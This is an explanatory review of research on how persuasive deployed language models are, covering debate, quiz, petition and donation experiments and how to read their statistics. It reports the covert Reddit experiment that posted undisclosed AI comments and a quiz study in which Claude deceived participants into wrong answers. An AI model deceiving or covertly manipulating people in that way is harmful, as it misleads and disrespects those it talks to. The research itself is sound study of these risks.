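# Independent measurements of how persuasive deployed language models are, 2024–2025, and the covert Reddit experiment

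## What is being measured when a language model persuades

Researchers measure a language model's persuasiveness by how far it changes what people think or do. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, ran short online debates with paid, consenting participants. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4, when given a few facts about the participants, shifted their opinions more than human opponents did. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, without telling the forum's users. The team's draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?*, put the comments' success rate at three to six times the human rate.

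Both projects were independent, meaning the researchers worked outside the companies that build the models. Both also tested deployed models, meaning ones already available to the public or to paying developers. Salvi and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI sold to developers. The Reddit team combined GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one of its three conditions, the Reddit team used a borderline case of a deployed model, a copy of GPT-4o that it had trained further on comments that had already persuaded people.

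Testing models already on sale is useful because whatever a researcher can get out of one through an ordinary developer account, a political campaign or a fraudster can probably get too, and because companies keep changing what they sell. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they assumed were the same size. Conversations with the older release moved political opinions by 8.6 percentage points, and conversations with the newer one moved them by 11.8. (A percentage point is one unit on a 0–100 scale of agreement, or the difference between two percentages.) The researchers attributed the gap to post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. Outsiders cannot inspect post-training at the big companies, so they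 have to test the resulting models.

### What the studies record

Most studies measure how strongly a person agrees with a statement before and after a conversation. Salvi and colleagues used a five-point scale and told each participant which side to argue. For participants arguing in favour, they reversed the scale, so that an agreement score of A became 6 − A and a rise always meant movement towards the opponent's side. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues averaged three items on 0–100 scales, which can register shifts too small to show on a five-point scale. On either scale, people who already agree have little room to agree more.

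The main worry about agreement scores is that they record only what participants say, usually minutes after the conversation. Some participants may be saying what the researchers seem to want to hear, and others may mean it but never act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this by having models ask people to sign real petitions. The models raised signing by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in the other, but the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second study. These are too few data points to rule out a moderate link. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the strongest strategies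 for changing attitudes and came last for signatures, which is a good reason not to treat a ranking of attitude effects as a ranking of effects on behaviour. The attitude effects were also concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, and the behavioural effects among people who already did.

Compliance with a suggested answer is closer to a real choice than a rating on an opinion scale is. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and paid them for correct ones. A persuader, human or AI, argued for an assigned answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Compliance is the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose that answer. Because the answers can be checked, this measure separates helpful persuasion from deception,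 which an opinion scale cannot do. However, the raw figure includes people who would have chosen the answer without being persuaded. Someone who guesses blindly complies half the time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, people chose it 89% of the time, but many of them would have known it anyway, so the researchers had a fifth of the quiz takers work alone for comparison. It is also unclear how far these results apply to firmly held views, since a person who is unsure of a trivia answer has fairly good reason to take advice.

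Donations are a useful measure because they cost the participant money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation, so one percentage point equals one extra penny per person on average. The average can rise because more people give or because givers give more, and the researchers had to separate the two. Giving away part of a bonus just received from the researchers is a small sacrifice, and a donation does not show that anyone's opinion changed, since the donor may already have liked the charity and only needed to be asked well.

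Some studies measure only how convincing a message seems. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that such ratings may overstate real influence. They preferred measures closer to belief or behaviour where a study included them.

### How r/changemyview works

The Reddit team relied on a measure that the forum's users had invented. A user, called the original poster, states a view and invites challenges. The posting rules quoted in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) require posters to explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, to hold the view personally while being open to changing it, and to be available to start replying within three hours. Direct replies must challenge or question at least one part of the view, but replies further down the thread may agree with it, so only direct replies can safely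 be counted as attempts to persuade.

When a comment changes an original poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (∆) and explains what changed. An automated account, DeltaBot, confirms each award and keeps a public tally for every user (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, *Winning Arguments*, 2016). A poster can award deltas to several commenters in one discussion.

The forum's rules also forbid undisclosed AI-generated text and bots. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team told users about these rules and described the forum as "a decidedly human space".

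The delta is an attractive measure because the people awarding it chose the topic, wrote down their own reasons, and were not taking a paid survey. But it is a yes-or-no signal, so it doesn't measure how much someone's view changed. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) point out in *Change My View?* that it covers full reversals, modified positions and mere concessions that the other side had a point. They also think it almost certainly understates smaller shifts, which posters may not bother to mark. Deltas also depend on things other than the argument, such as how early a challenger arrives. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two to arrive were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, and early arrival still helped among people commenting on the forum for the first time.

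The users are also unusual because they came to a forum whose stated purpose is to change their minds. A success rate there may not carry over to people who never asked for an argument.

### Compared with whom

A persuasive effect is the change in people's stated views or choices caused by a message or conversation, measured against a comparison group. The choice of group determines what is being measured. The simplest control group receives no message, and subtracting its change removes whatever would have happened anyway, including the effect of being asked the same question twice. A control group that chats with an AI about something neutral also removes the effect of having a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. Comparing the model with a human persuader tests whether it is more persuasive than a person, and the result depends on who that person is.

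Suppose everyone starts at 40 on a 0–100 scale of agreement, and people who talk with a language model end at 50 on average.

| What the comparison group received | Its average afterwards | The model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 41 | +9 |
| A neutral chat with an AI | 42 | +8 |
| Arguments from a crowd worker | 46 | +4 |
| Arguments from a trained persuader | 51 | −1 |

The model is the same in every row, but three writers could correctly describe its persuasiveness in different ways. One could report that it shifts opinion by nine points. Another could say it is twice as persuasive as a human, because it beats the neutral chat by eight points and the crowd worker beats the neutral chat by four. A third could say it is less persuasive than an expert.

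Real data show the same pattern, though less dramatically. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems outperformed randomly chosen crowd workers by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, are the cheapest human opponents to recruit and have often had little reason to try hard. Liu and colleagues argue that unmotivated opponents can inflate an AI's apparent superiority, so they paid their human persuaders for success. The software used in an experiment can also bias the comparison. The 2026 experiments barred everyone from pasting text, to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people who would otherwise have used prepared answers.

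The best comparison depends on which use of AI is the concern. The relevant comparison is with no message if a campaign would use AI to reach voters whom nobody now contacts, and with human canvassers if it would use AI to replace them.

### Chance, and what counts as a difference

If participants in a persuasion experiment could choose their opponent, those who picked the AI might be younger or more curious, and that might explain any difference in persuasion. Random assignment prevents this by making the groups similar on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure, so the remaining difference reflects the treatment plus chance. The groups can still become unbalanced if people drop out. Dropout differed between groups in two of the four 2026 experiments with experts, but the AI's lead stayed above zero when Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated it under pessimistic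 assumptions about the missing people. The Reddit team randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but it did not randomize between AI and human comments, and took its human baseline from whatever ordinary users had written.

Many of these studies are preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly filed the design and main analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder for them to try several comparisons and report the most flattering one.

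Chance itself calls for a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they calculated would contain the true value. For a difference between two averages the interval is roughly

difference ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s is the spread of scores in each group (the standard deviation) and n is the number of people in it. In the quiz study, compliance was 7.6 points higher with Claude than with human persuaders. The standard deviations were about 20 and 19, and there were roughly 350 quiz takers in each group. The formula gives a margin of about 2.9 points, so the interval runs from 4.7 to 10.6. Halving that margin would take four times as many people. No sample size, however, would repair a badly chosen comparison group, because the interval accounts only for chance.

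Some studies report an odds ratio instead, as Salvi and colleagues did for their debates. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 30% of people move towards a human opponent, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.8 raises the odds to 0.77, which is a probability of 44%. In this invented example, "80% higher odds" means 14 more people in every hundred, not 80% more people.

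Readers most often go wrong by taking a result that falls short of statistical significance as evidence of no difference. When GPT-4 had no personal facts about its opponent, its estimated odds of winning someone over were 21% higher than a human's, with a p-value of 0.31. That means a gap at least this large would turn up in about 31% of experiments even if there were no true difference. The estimate and the p-value together imply a 95% interval from roughly 16% lower odds to 76% higher, so the experiment was too small to show whether GPT-4 was slightly less persuasive than the humans, equally persuasive or much more persuasive.

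To show that two persuaders are equally effective, a researcher has to set in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then obtain an interval that lies wholly inside that margin. One comparison from 2026 comes close. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, its lead over coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. That is enough to call a tie if a two-point difference is negligible, but not if a single point matters, as it might to a campaign in a close election.

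A narrow interval around zero can mislead when the average combines dissimilar studies. Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons of models and humans from seven papers, covering 17,422 participants, and found a mean difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But they attributed about three quarters of the variation between the estimates to real differences between the studies, which used different models, topics and formats. An average near zero could result if models and people were evenly matched everywhere, or if models won in some settings and lost in others.

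## The experiment in which GPT-4 debated people

Short online debates are one setting in which a model did better than people. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and Robert West ran 600 such debates, half between two people and half between a person and GPT-4. They released early results in a March 2024 preprint, before they had finished collecting data. They published the full results in 2025 as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. In September 2026 they corrected one of the article's main claims.

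The main finding is that people whose GPT-4 opponent knew six facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position than people who debated another person. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the effect is much smaller than "81%" suggests to most readers, and since the correction it has been unclear how much the six facts contributed to it.

### How a debate worked

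The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person debated once and received US$3.15 for about 16 minutes. They first filled in a survey giving their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software took everyone who had finished the survey and randomly assigned each of them an opponent, a topic and a side. In the personalized conditions, the opponent could see the participant's six answers.

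Before learning which side they would argue, participants had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent's and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. The researchers then told them which it was.

Salvi and colleagues first ruled out questions that call for research or specialist knowledge, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. This probably helped the human debaters, since a model can produce far more facts in four minutes than most people can. The researchers then asked US residents to rate 60 candidate topics, and dropped the ones on which nearly everybody agreed and the ones that raters found hard to debate. The remaining 30 included whether the penny should stay in circulation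 and whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

They sorted the topics into three groups of ten, according to how strongly the raters felt about them. They varied the kind of opponent, whether the opponent had the personal facts, and the topic group, which gave a 2 × 2 × 3 design with 12 conditions. Each condition had 50 debates, five on each topic. The 600 debates took 900 participants because half of the debates had a person on both sides. The main analysis uses 750 of these people and leaves out the 150 who had read their opponent's details, since the question was how an informed opponent affects someone without that information.

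The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. In the personalized condition, they also gave it the six facts, marked political orientation as important, and told it to use the information "astutely" without ever mentioning it. The human debaters wrote more than GPT-4 did, so its advantage did not come from writing at greater length. In the 2026 experiments with experts, by contrast, the AI's lead over coached debaters vanished once it had to write at human speed and length.

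### The three comparisons with an ordinary human opponent

Answers on a five-point scale have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not mean the same as the step from 3 to 4. Salvi and colleagues therefore used a statistical model designed for ordered answers, called a partial proportional odds model. Let Ã be a participant's final agreement with the opponent's side. For each cut-off a from 1 to 4, the model can be written as

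log [P(Ã > a) / P(Ã ≤ a)] = c + (effect of the starting score) + β,

where c is a constant for that cut-off and β depends on the type of opponent. For an ordinary human opponent β is zero, and for any other opponent e^β is the odds ratio. The model assumes that a change of opponent multiplies the odds by the same factor at all four cut-offs, while the influence of the starting score may differ from one cut-off to the next.

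The table gives each estimate as a change in the odds, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Opponent, compared with a human who lacks the facts | Preprint (820 people) | Journal article (900 people) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.7% [+26.3, +161.4] | +81.2% [+26.0, +160.7] |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.3% [−16.7, +76.6] | +21.9% [−16.2, +77.3] |
| Human with the facts | −17.4% [−46.1, +26.5] | −15.7% [−42.2, +23.0] |

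The preprint had fewer participants because the researchers had run only 110 of the 150 debates in which one human received facts about the other. Running the remaining 40 changed the results very little. The estimates for the other groups also moved slightly, presumably because one regression produces all three estimates.

Only the first comparison has an interval that excludes zero. The estimate for GPT-4 without the facts is inconclusive, so Salvi and colleagues claim too much when they describe plain GPT-4 as "on par" with human opponents in their discussion. Judging by the width of the interval, an experiment of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if GPT-4's true odds were about 70% higher. If the true advantage was the estimated 22%, they would have needed roughly seven times as many participants for the same chance of detecting it.

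The estimate for humans who received the facts is inconclusive too. They may have done slightly worse than humans without them, or slightly better.

### What 81% higher odds amounts to

The study's other often-quoted number, 64.4%, is the same result expressed as a probability. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 0.644. The figure compares two participants who start with the same opinion, one of whom debates personalized GPT-4 while the other debates a person. When the two finish at different points on the scale, the one who debated GPT-4 agrees more with the opponent about 64.4% of the time.

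Ties are bound to be common on a scale with only five points. If, hypothetically, 30% of pairs tied, personalized GPT-4 would come out ahead in 45% of all pairs and the human in 25%. Two equally persuasive opponents would each score 50% on this measure.

The number of extra people an odds ratio of 1.812 represents depends on how many would have reached a given level of agreement anyway. Suppose 40% of people would finish above some point on the scale after debating a human. Multiplying their odds of 0.667 by 1.812 gives 1.208, or about 55% of people, which is a little over a third more. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting shares and for both ends of the confidence interval.

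| Share above the chosen level after debating a human | After debating personalized GPT-4 | Range implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 12% to 22% |
| 40% | 55% | 46% to 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 75% to 86% |

Salvi and colleagues also ran an ordinary linear regression, which treats the steps on the scale as equal. They consider it less suitable for this kind of data, but its result is easier to picture. Debating personalized GPT-4 moved people 0.36 of a point further towards their opponent than debating a human did, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. This is 9% of the four-point range of the 1-to-5 scale, and the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 15%.

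Journalists who misreported the result usually read odds as probabilities or forgot the ties. After the preprint came out, Croft (2024), in *ChatGPT’s current iteration is almost twice as persuasive as the average human*, took an 81.7% rise in the odds to mean that GPT-4 was nearly twice as persuasive. In its press release, which appears in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, the journal's publisher first described GPT-4 as more persuasive 64% of the time, and its only error there was to omit the ties. A few paragraphs later, it wrongly called GPT-4 "64.4% more persuasive".

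Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* repeated the second version and added that GPT-4 "reliably wins debates", although the debates had no judges and no winners. According to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*, GPT-4 outperformed humans in 64% of debates and was 81% more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments. Both numbers in fact describe the tailored condition, and neither is the share of debates in which anyone changed their mind. "81% more persuasive" and "81% more likely" are both wrong because the experiment has no scale of persuasiveness on which 81% would be a meaningful increase.

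### How far opinions moved

In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues reported that people who debated personalized GPT-4 finished 0.14 of a point closer to their opponent's side than they had started, while people who debated another person finished 0.22 of a point further away. Personalized GPT-4's lead of 0.36 of a point over human opponents is the difference between these two changes, so more than half of it comes from people hardening their views against human opponents. With 150 participants and a standard deviation of 1.18, the 0.14 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.33, so the data do not clearly show that debating personalized GPT-4 moved people towards its side.

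Participants' views hardened on average in every condition except the one with personalized GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the format was partly responsible, because participants wrote their own case before reading their opponent's, and arguing for a position can make a person believe it more. If so, personalized GPT-4 mainly cancelled out this self-persuasion. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because it had no group that wrote arguments without facing an opponent and no group that skipped the debate. It works well for comparing opponents, but is much less informative about how GPT-4 would affect someone who only reads its messages and has no side to defend.

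Sides were assigned at random, so somebody who opposed school uniforms might have to argue for them while GPT-4 argued against. If that person finished more firmly opposed, the score would count it as persuasion, although GPT-4 had only reinforced an existing opinion. The regression adjusts for each person's initial opinion, so this does not bias the comparison between opponents. But the result averages together people whom GPT-4 moved away from their initial view and people whose initial view it strengthened, and the worry about AI persuasion is mostly about the first group.

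### Whether the personal facts made the difference

GPT-4 clearly beat humans when it had the facts and did not clearly beat them without, but this does not establish that the facts made it persuasive. One estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two are not reliably different from each other. Testing the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with them directly against GPT-4 without them. Dividing the odds ratios, 1.812 by 1.219, gives about 1.49, so the odds of agreement were roughly 49% higher when GPT-4 had the facts than when it did not.

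Both the preprint and the original journal article reported a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, and the researchers concluded that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperformed the untailored version. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected an error in the calculation and put the p-value at 0.07, with an interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. They say the result is due to small groups and now advise against attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalization alone.

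A result of 0.07 is only slightly weaker evidence than 0.04, and the best guess is still that the facts helped. But the direct comparison was the main support for the study's most alarming conclusion, which now rests on weaker evidence. In *AI's new power of persuasion*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where three of the four researchers worked, West called the preprint's finding "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. The analogy only makes sense if the model's power comes from knowing about the individual.

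The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Having that information multiplied the odds by about 1.49 for GPT-4 and by 0.84 for humans, a ratio of roughly 1.76. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the four groups as independent, puts that ratio between about 1.0 and 3.1. A ratio of 1.0 would mean no difference, so this conclusion is also of borderline significance. It depends partly on humans apparently having done worse with the information than without it, which may be due more to the time limit than to a lack of skill.

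If personalization worked, it is not obvious how. Salvi and colleagues analysed the text of the debates with software that counts types of words. GPT-4 used more logical and analytical language, while humans used more first-person singular pronouns and wrote text that was easier to read. Giving GPT-4 personal information about its opponent made almost no difference to its style. The researchers suggest that personalization changed which issues GPT-4 raised but not how it wrote about them. This is plausible, and counting words would be a poor way to detect it, because arguments about small businesses and hospitals can have the same tone and share of pronouns. In the EPFL article, West suggested that models have absorbed patterns of successful argument from millions of online threads, though he considered the mechanism an open question.

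After the correction, it is also possible that the personal facts did little and GPT-4 did better in one group than in the other by chance. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's political messages, although their participants read messages and did not debate. Salvi and colleagues expect that richer data, such as personality traits, would probably produce stronger effects, but their experiment did not test this. The computer scientist David Losada cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025) that outside a study, a persuader may not have access to facts such as a person's ethnicity or political affiliation.

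### Strong opinions, and recognizing the AI

When the researchers analysed each group of topics separately, personalized GPT-4 kept a significant lead on low- and medium-strength topics. On high-strength topics, its odds were an estimated 64.2% higher, with an interval from 14.7% lower to 216.1% higher. That estimate is not much below the overall one, and each condition had only 50 debates on these topics, so the data are compatible with either no effect on strongly held opinions or a larger effect than on any others. They don't establish Gizmodo's reading that GPT-4 would do no better than anyone else in an argument at the Thanksgiving table.

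The grouping was also a poor guide to what people feel strongly about. The preprint lists abortion and the death penalty among the low-strength topics and school uniforms among the high-strength ones. Salvi and colleagues defined a topic's strength as the average distance from neutral in 20 raters' answers, and found that it correlated very poorly with how strongly their own participants felt. The participants' own starting positions were more informative. Those who began one step from neutral had 73% higher odds of changing their answer, in either direction, than those who began at neutral, while those who began at the extremes showed no detectable difference from the neutral group.

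Among demographic traits, only political affiliation had a significant effect. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of agreeing with their opponent after the debate, with an interval from 6% to 141%. The researchers looked at many traits at once, so a single significant result could easily be due to chance.

About three in four of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI. People who debated other people were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Evidently GPT-4 did not need to pass as human to do well in these debates. Participants who believed they had faced an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing with their opponent, with an interval from 3% to 83%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede a point to a machine than to a person, or that they may have read an unusually good argument and inferred that a machine wrote it.

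If the first reason fully explained the result, GPT-4's lead might reflect politeness or saved face more than the quality of its arguments. To check, the researchers added people's beliefs about whether their opponent was human or AI to the regression, and the estimate for personalized GPT-4 fell only from 81.2% to 70.2%. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants reported their belief after the debate, which could have influenced both that belief and their opinion. Adjusting for something the treatment may have changed can introduce bias. A better test would tell some participants in advance whom they were facing and leave the others to guess, and the researchers propose something similar for future work.

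### How fair a test it was

The researchers had preregistered nine conditions, combining three kinds of opponent with three groups of topics, and had listed humans with personal facts as an optional extra if resources allowed. They ran that extra condition in full and described the experiment as a 2 × 2 × 3 design. This departure from the plan looks minor, because they disclosed it, it added data without discarding any, and they report that their originally planned analysis gives consistent results.

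Data cleaning required somewhat more judgement. The researchers banned participants from using AI tools, then read the debates and removed 20 with clear signs of AI use or plagiarism and 13 with unusable or incomplete answers. They replaced the excluded participants with new ones. The analysts knew which condition each debate belonged to. Any undetected AI-written text would have made the human side more like GPT-4, which would tend to shrink the measured gap.

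A more serious concern is that the human debaters did not choose their sides. People may argue badly for a view they reject, while GPT-4 has no such handicap. When the researchers added the human opponents' own opinions to the regression, they found no significant effect (P = 0.22). When they kept only the debates in which the opponent's assigned side matched their prior opinion, personalized GPT-4's advantage grew to 122.8% higher odds. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with an interval from 6.2% to 367.3%, but the result still counts against the idea that GPT-4's advantage came entirely from people arguing half-heartedly for views they rejected.

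The time limits are harder to dismiss, and the researchers had no check on their effect. People had four minutes to think of an opening argument and type it, and those given their opponent's details also had to read and use them in that time. GPT-4 can do all of this in seconds. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may have weakened the human debaters, especially the ones with personal facts. GPT-4's speed is a legitimate advantage when judging what it can do in a live chat, but the time limits make the experiment an unfair test of whether people are worse than GPT-4 at adapting an argument to a listener.

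It is unclear how far the results apply in other settings. Salvi and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because real arguments online have no fixed stages and often involve people who know each other. Their participants knew they were in an experiment, and Prolific's users differ from the general population. Only 4.8% of the sample was 65 or older. Outside experts consulted by Science Media Centre Spain disagreed about how much this matters. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who teaches at a business school in Toulouse, thought the same mechanisms would apply in Spain. Before drawing that conclusion, Losada wanted to see tests in other languages and with people from other countries, and a third expert, Josep Curto, wanted tests of other models, such as Claude and Llama. Losada and Curto have the stronger case, because the study used one model, in English, with American crowd workers, and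 so could not measure how much the result depends on the model, the language or the country.

The identity of the human opponents may matter most. They received a fixed payment for completing a debate and earned nothing extra for succeeding, although the researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible. Liu and colleagues later paid their human persuaders for results for this reason. The study also didn't include anyone who argues for a living. The headline of Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, claims much more than a comparison with crowd workers can support. *This House Debates AI*, a later test against experienced debaters, describes weak human baselines as a common problem in this literature. Salvi and colleagues recommended repeating the comparison with competitive debaters and people who work in political campaigns.

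## Other experiments that set models against human persuaders

GPT-4's human opponents were crowd workers paid a flat fee, so its lead might have disappeared against people with more skill or motivation. Other researchers have compared models with a wider range of people, from strangers with no particular wish to persuade anyone to world-championship debaters. If weak opposition explained the models' successes, their lead should shrink against stronger humans. It does shrink within the largest set of experiments, but the model did worst in the study with the least motivated humans.

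### Casual conversation in Hebrew

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, compared GPT-4 with ordinary conversation partners. They picked five yes-or-no questions that divided a test group of Israelis, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat and whether to raise child allowances. In their main experiment, 200 people answered the questions before and after either chatting with a partner on the messaging app Telegram or reading five short paragraphs written by a partner. Half had a human partner and half had GPT-4, which made four groups of 50.

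Havin and Kleinman concluded that the model and the people in their experiment were about equally persuasive. Participants changed 23.6% of their answers after chatting with a person and 19.2% after chatting with the model. After reading paragraphs, they changed 21.2% if a person had written them and 18.4% if the model had. None of these differences was statistically significant.

These human partners should have been the easiest to beat in any of the studies. They were told only to cover all five topics and stop when they felt they had finished. The bot was told to be assertive, use examples and acknowledge counterarguments, but it still did slightly worse than they did.

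However, the study is too small to tell a tie from a meaningful human lead. Each group gave 250 answers, of which 59 changed after a chat with a human and 48 after a chat with the bot. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from a 12-point human lead to a 3-point bot lead, and the true interval may be wider because each person contributed five answers. In two preliminary rounds with a few dozen people each, the bot had the higher rate, 23.6% against 21%. Havin and Kleinman also report a Bayesian test, which compares how well "no difference" and "some difference" predict the data. They read its result for the chats, 3.42, as moderate support for no difference. But they label it BF₁₀, which conventionally measures support for a difference, so presumably they inverted the ratio without renaming it.

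The measure is also imprecise. It counts any changed answer, including a move away from the partner's position, and no group answered the questions twice without a persuasion attempt in between, so some of the changes may be second thoughts. Havin and Kleinman partly address this by showing that people changed their answers more often when they had started out disagreeing with their partner, especially in chats. But some people who read the bot's paragraphs changed their answers even though they had agreed with it from the start. Such changes make a real difference harder to detect.

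Two design choices may also have made the bot less persuasive. A second model, GPT-4o, shortened each of the bot's messages and rephrased it in the user's style, which could have removed useful detail. The researchers also told participants in advance whether they would be talking to a bot, so that nobody would discover it halfway through and lose interest.

### Crowd workers paid to succeed

In the quiz study, both the human persuaders and the quiz takers could earn bonuses. The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific in February 2025 and paid each £5. The 50 most persuasive of the about 350 human persuaders, or roughly one in seven, earned another £10, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers among those who faced a persuader.

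Each quiz taker was paired with a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all ten questions and had two to three minutes to discuss each one. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Some offered a true answer and an invented one, such as "Lassie Armstrong" as the first person on the moon. The rest asked what would happen in two weeks, such as whether New York would be warmer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might mislead them. Claude was told that the exercise was a game between consenting players in which lying was fine, and that it should write casually, with the occasional typo.

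Quiz takers followed their partner's advice 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. When the partner argued for the right answer, they followed Claude 88.6% of the time and humans 85.1%, a difference of 3.5 points (interval 0.8 to 6.1). When the partner argued for a wrong answer, they followed Claude 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%, a difference of 10.3 points (interval 5.9 to 14.8). Claude's lead was therefore about three times as large for deception as for honest advice.

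Part of this asymmetry arises because honest persuaders had less room to change people's scores. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so an honest persuader could raise the score by at most 30 points, while a dishonest one could lower it by up to 70. When the researchers dropped the twelve questions that more than 90% of people working alone got right, Claude's lead for honest advice fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). Its lead for deception stayed close to ten points.

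Compared with the people who worked alone, Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 points when it was deceptive. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they were honest and lowered it by the same amount when they were deceptive, so Claude's deception reduced accuracy nearly twice as much as theirs.

The paper first appeared in May 2025 under a title that claimed, without qualification, that language models are more persuasive than incentivized people. The researchers then repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the paper's current title is about when and why models win. For the follow-up, they replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. They recruited 374 people to face DeepSeek and 185 to work alone, but no new human persuaders, so the human figures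 come from the first experiment. Because nobody was randomly assigned to either DeepSeek or a human persuader, differences between the two sets of recruits could account for part of any gap.

The next table shows how often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer on trivia and invented alternatives, the two kinds of question that both experiments used.

| Persuader | All questions | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
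|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 59.3% | 89.8% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 62.6% | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 94.0% | 40.0% |

The researchers concluded that DeepSeek beat people only at deception. On these questions, the two models differed by more (4.6 points) than DeepSeek and the humans did (3.2 points), so a general claim about "AI" and "humans" would miss the differences between models. However, the comparison between models was exploratory, and the two faced different participants.

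Claude's lead over the humans also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question by roughly one point with each further question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate stayed flat. The models' success rate fell because quiz takers followed their deceptive advice less often, while compliance with their honest advice held steady. Quiz takers who had resisted a false answer from a model became less willing to follow that model afterwards, which did not happen with human partners.

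One plausible explanation is that people trust a very confident adviser less once they catch it being wrong. Each of GPT-4's debates covered only one topic, so participants had no such opportunity, and one-off experiments may therefore overstate how persuasive a deceptive model could be over repeated conversations. However, the whole quiz session took about half an hour, so it is weak evidence of what would happen over weeks.

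About nine in ten of the people who faced Claude recognized it as an AI, while those with human partners were almost evenly split on whether their partner was human or an AI. Those who wrongly thought their human partner was an AI did not differ significantly in compliance from those who guessed correctly. In the GPT-4 debates, however, people who believed they had faced an AI agreed more with their opponent. The quiz comparison is weak evidence that the belief makes no difference, because it covers only about 320 people and their beliefs were not randomly assigned.

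### Debaters and professional canvassers

A bonus motivates people but does not make them good at persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the hardest test so far, and the best guide to what current models can do, in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They first reported the results in June 2026 and revised the paper in November. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and 295 humans served as persuaders. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and the older GPT-4o.

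Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, legalise assisted suicide or raise the state pension age. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model. Conversations could run up to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers prompted the models to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

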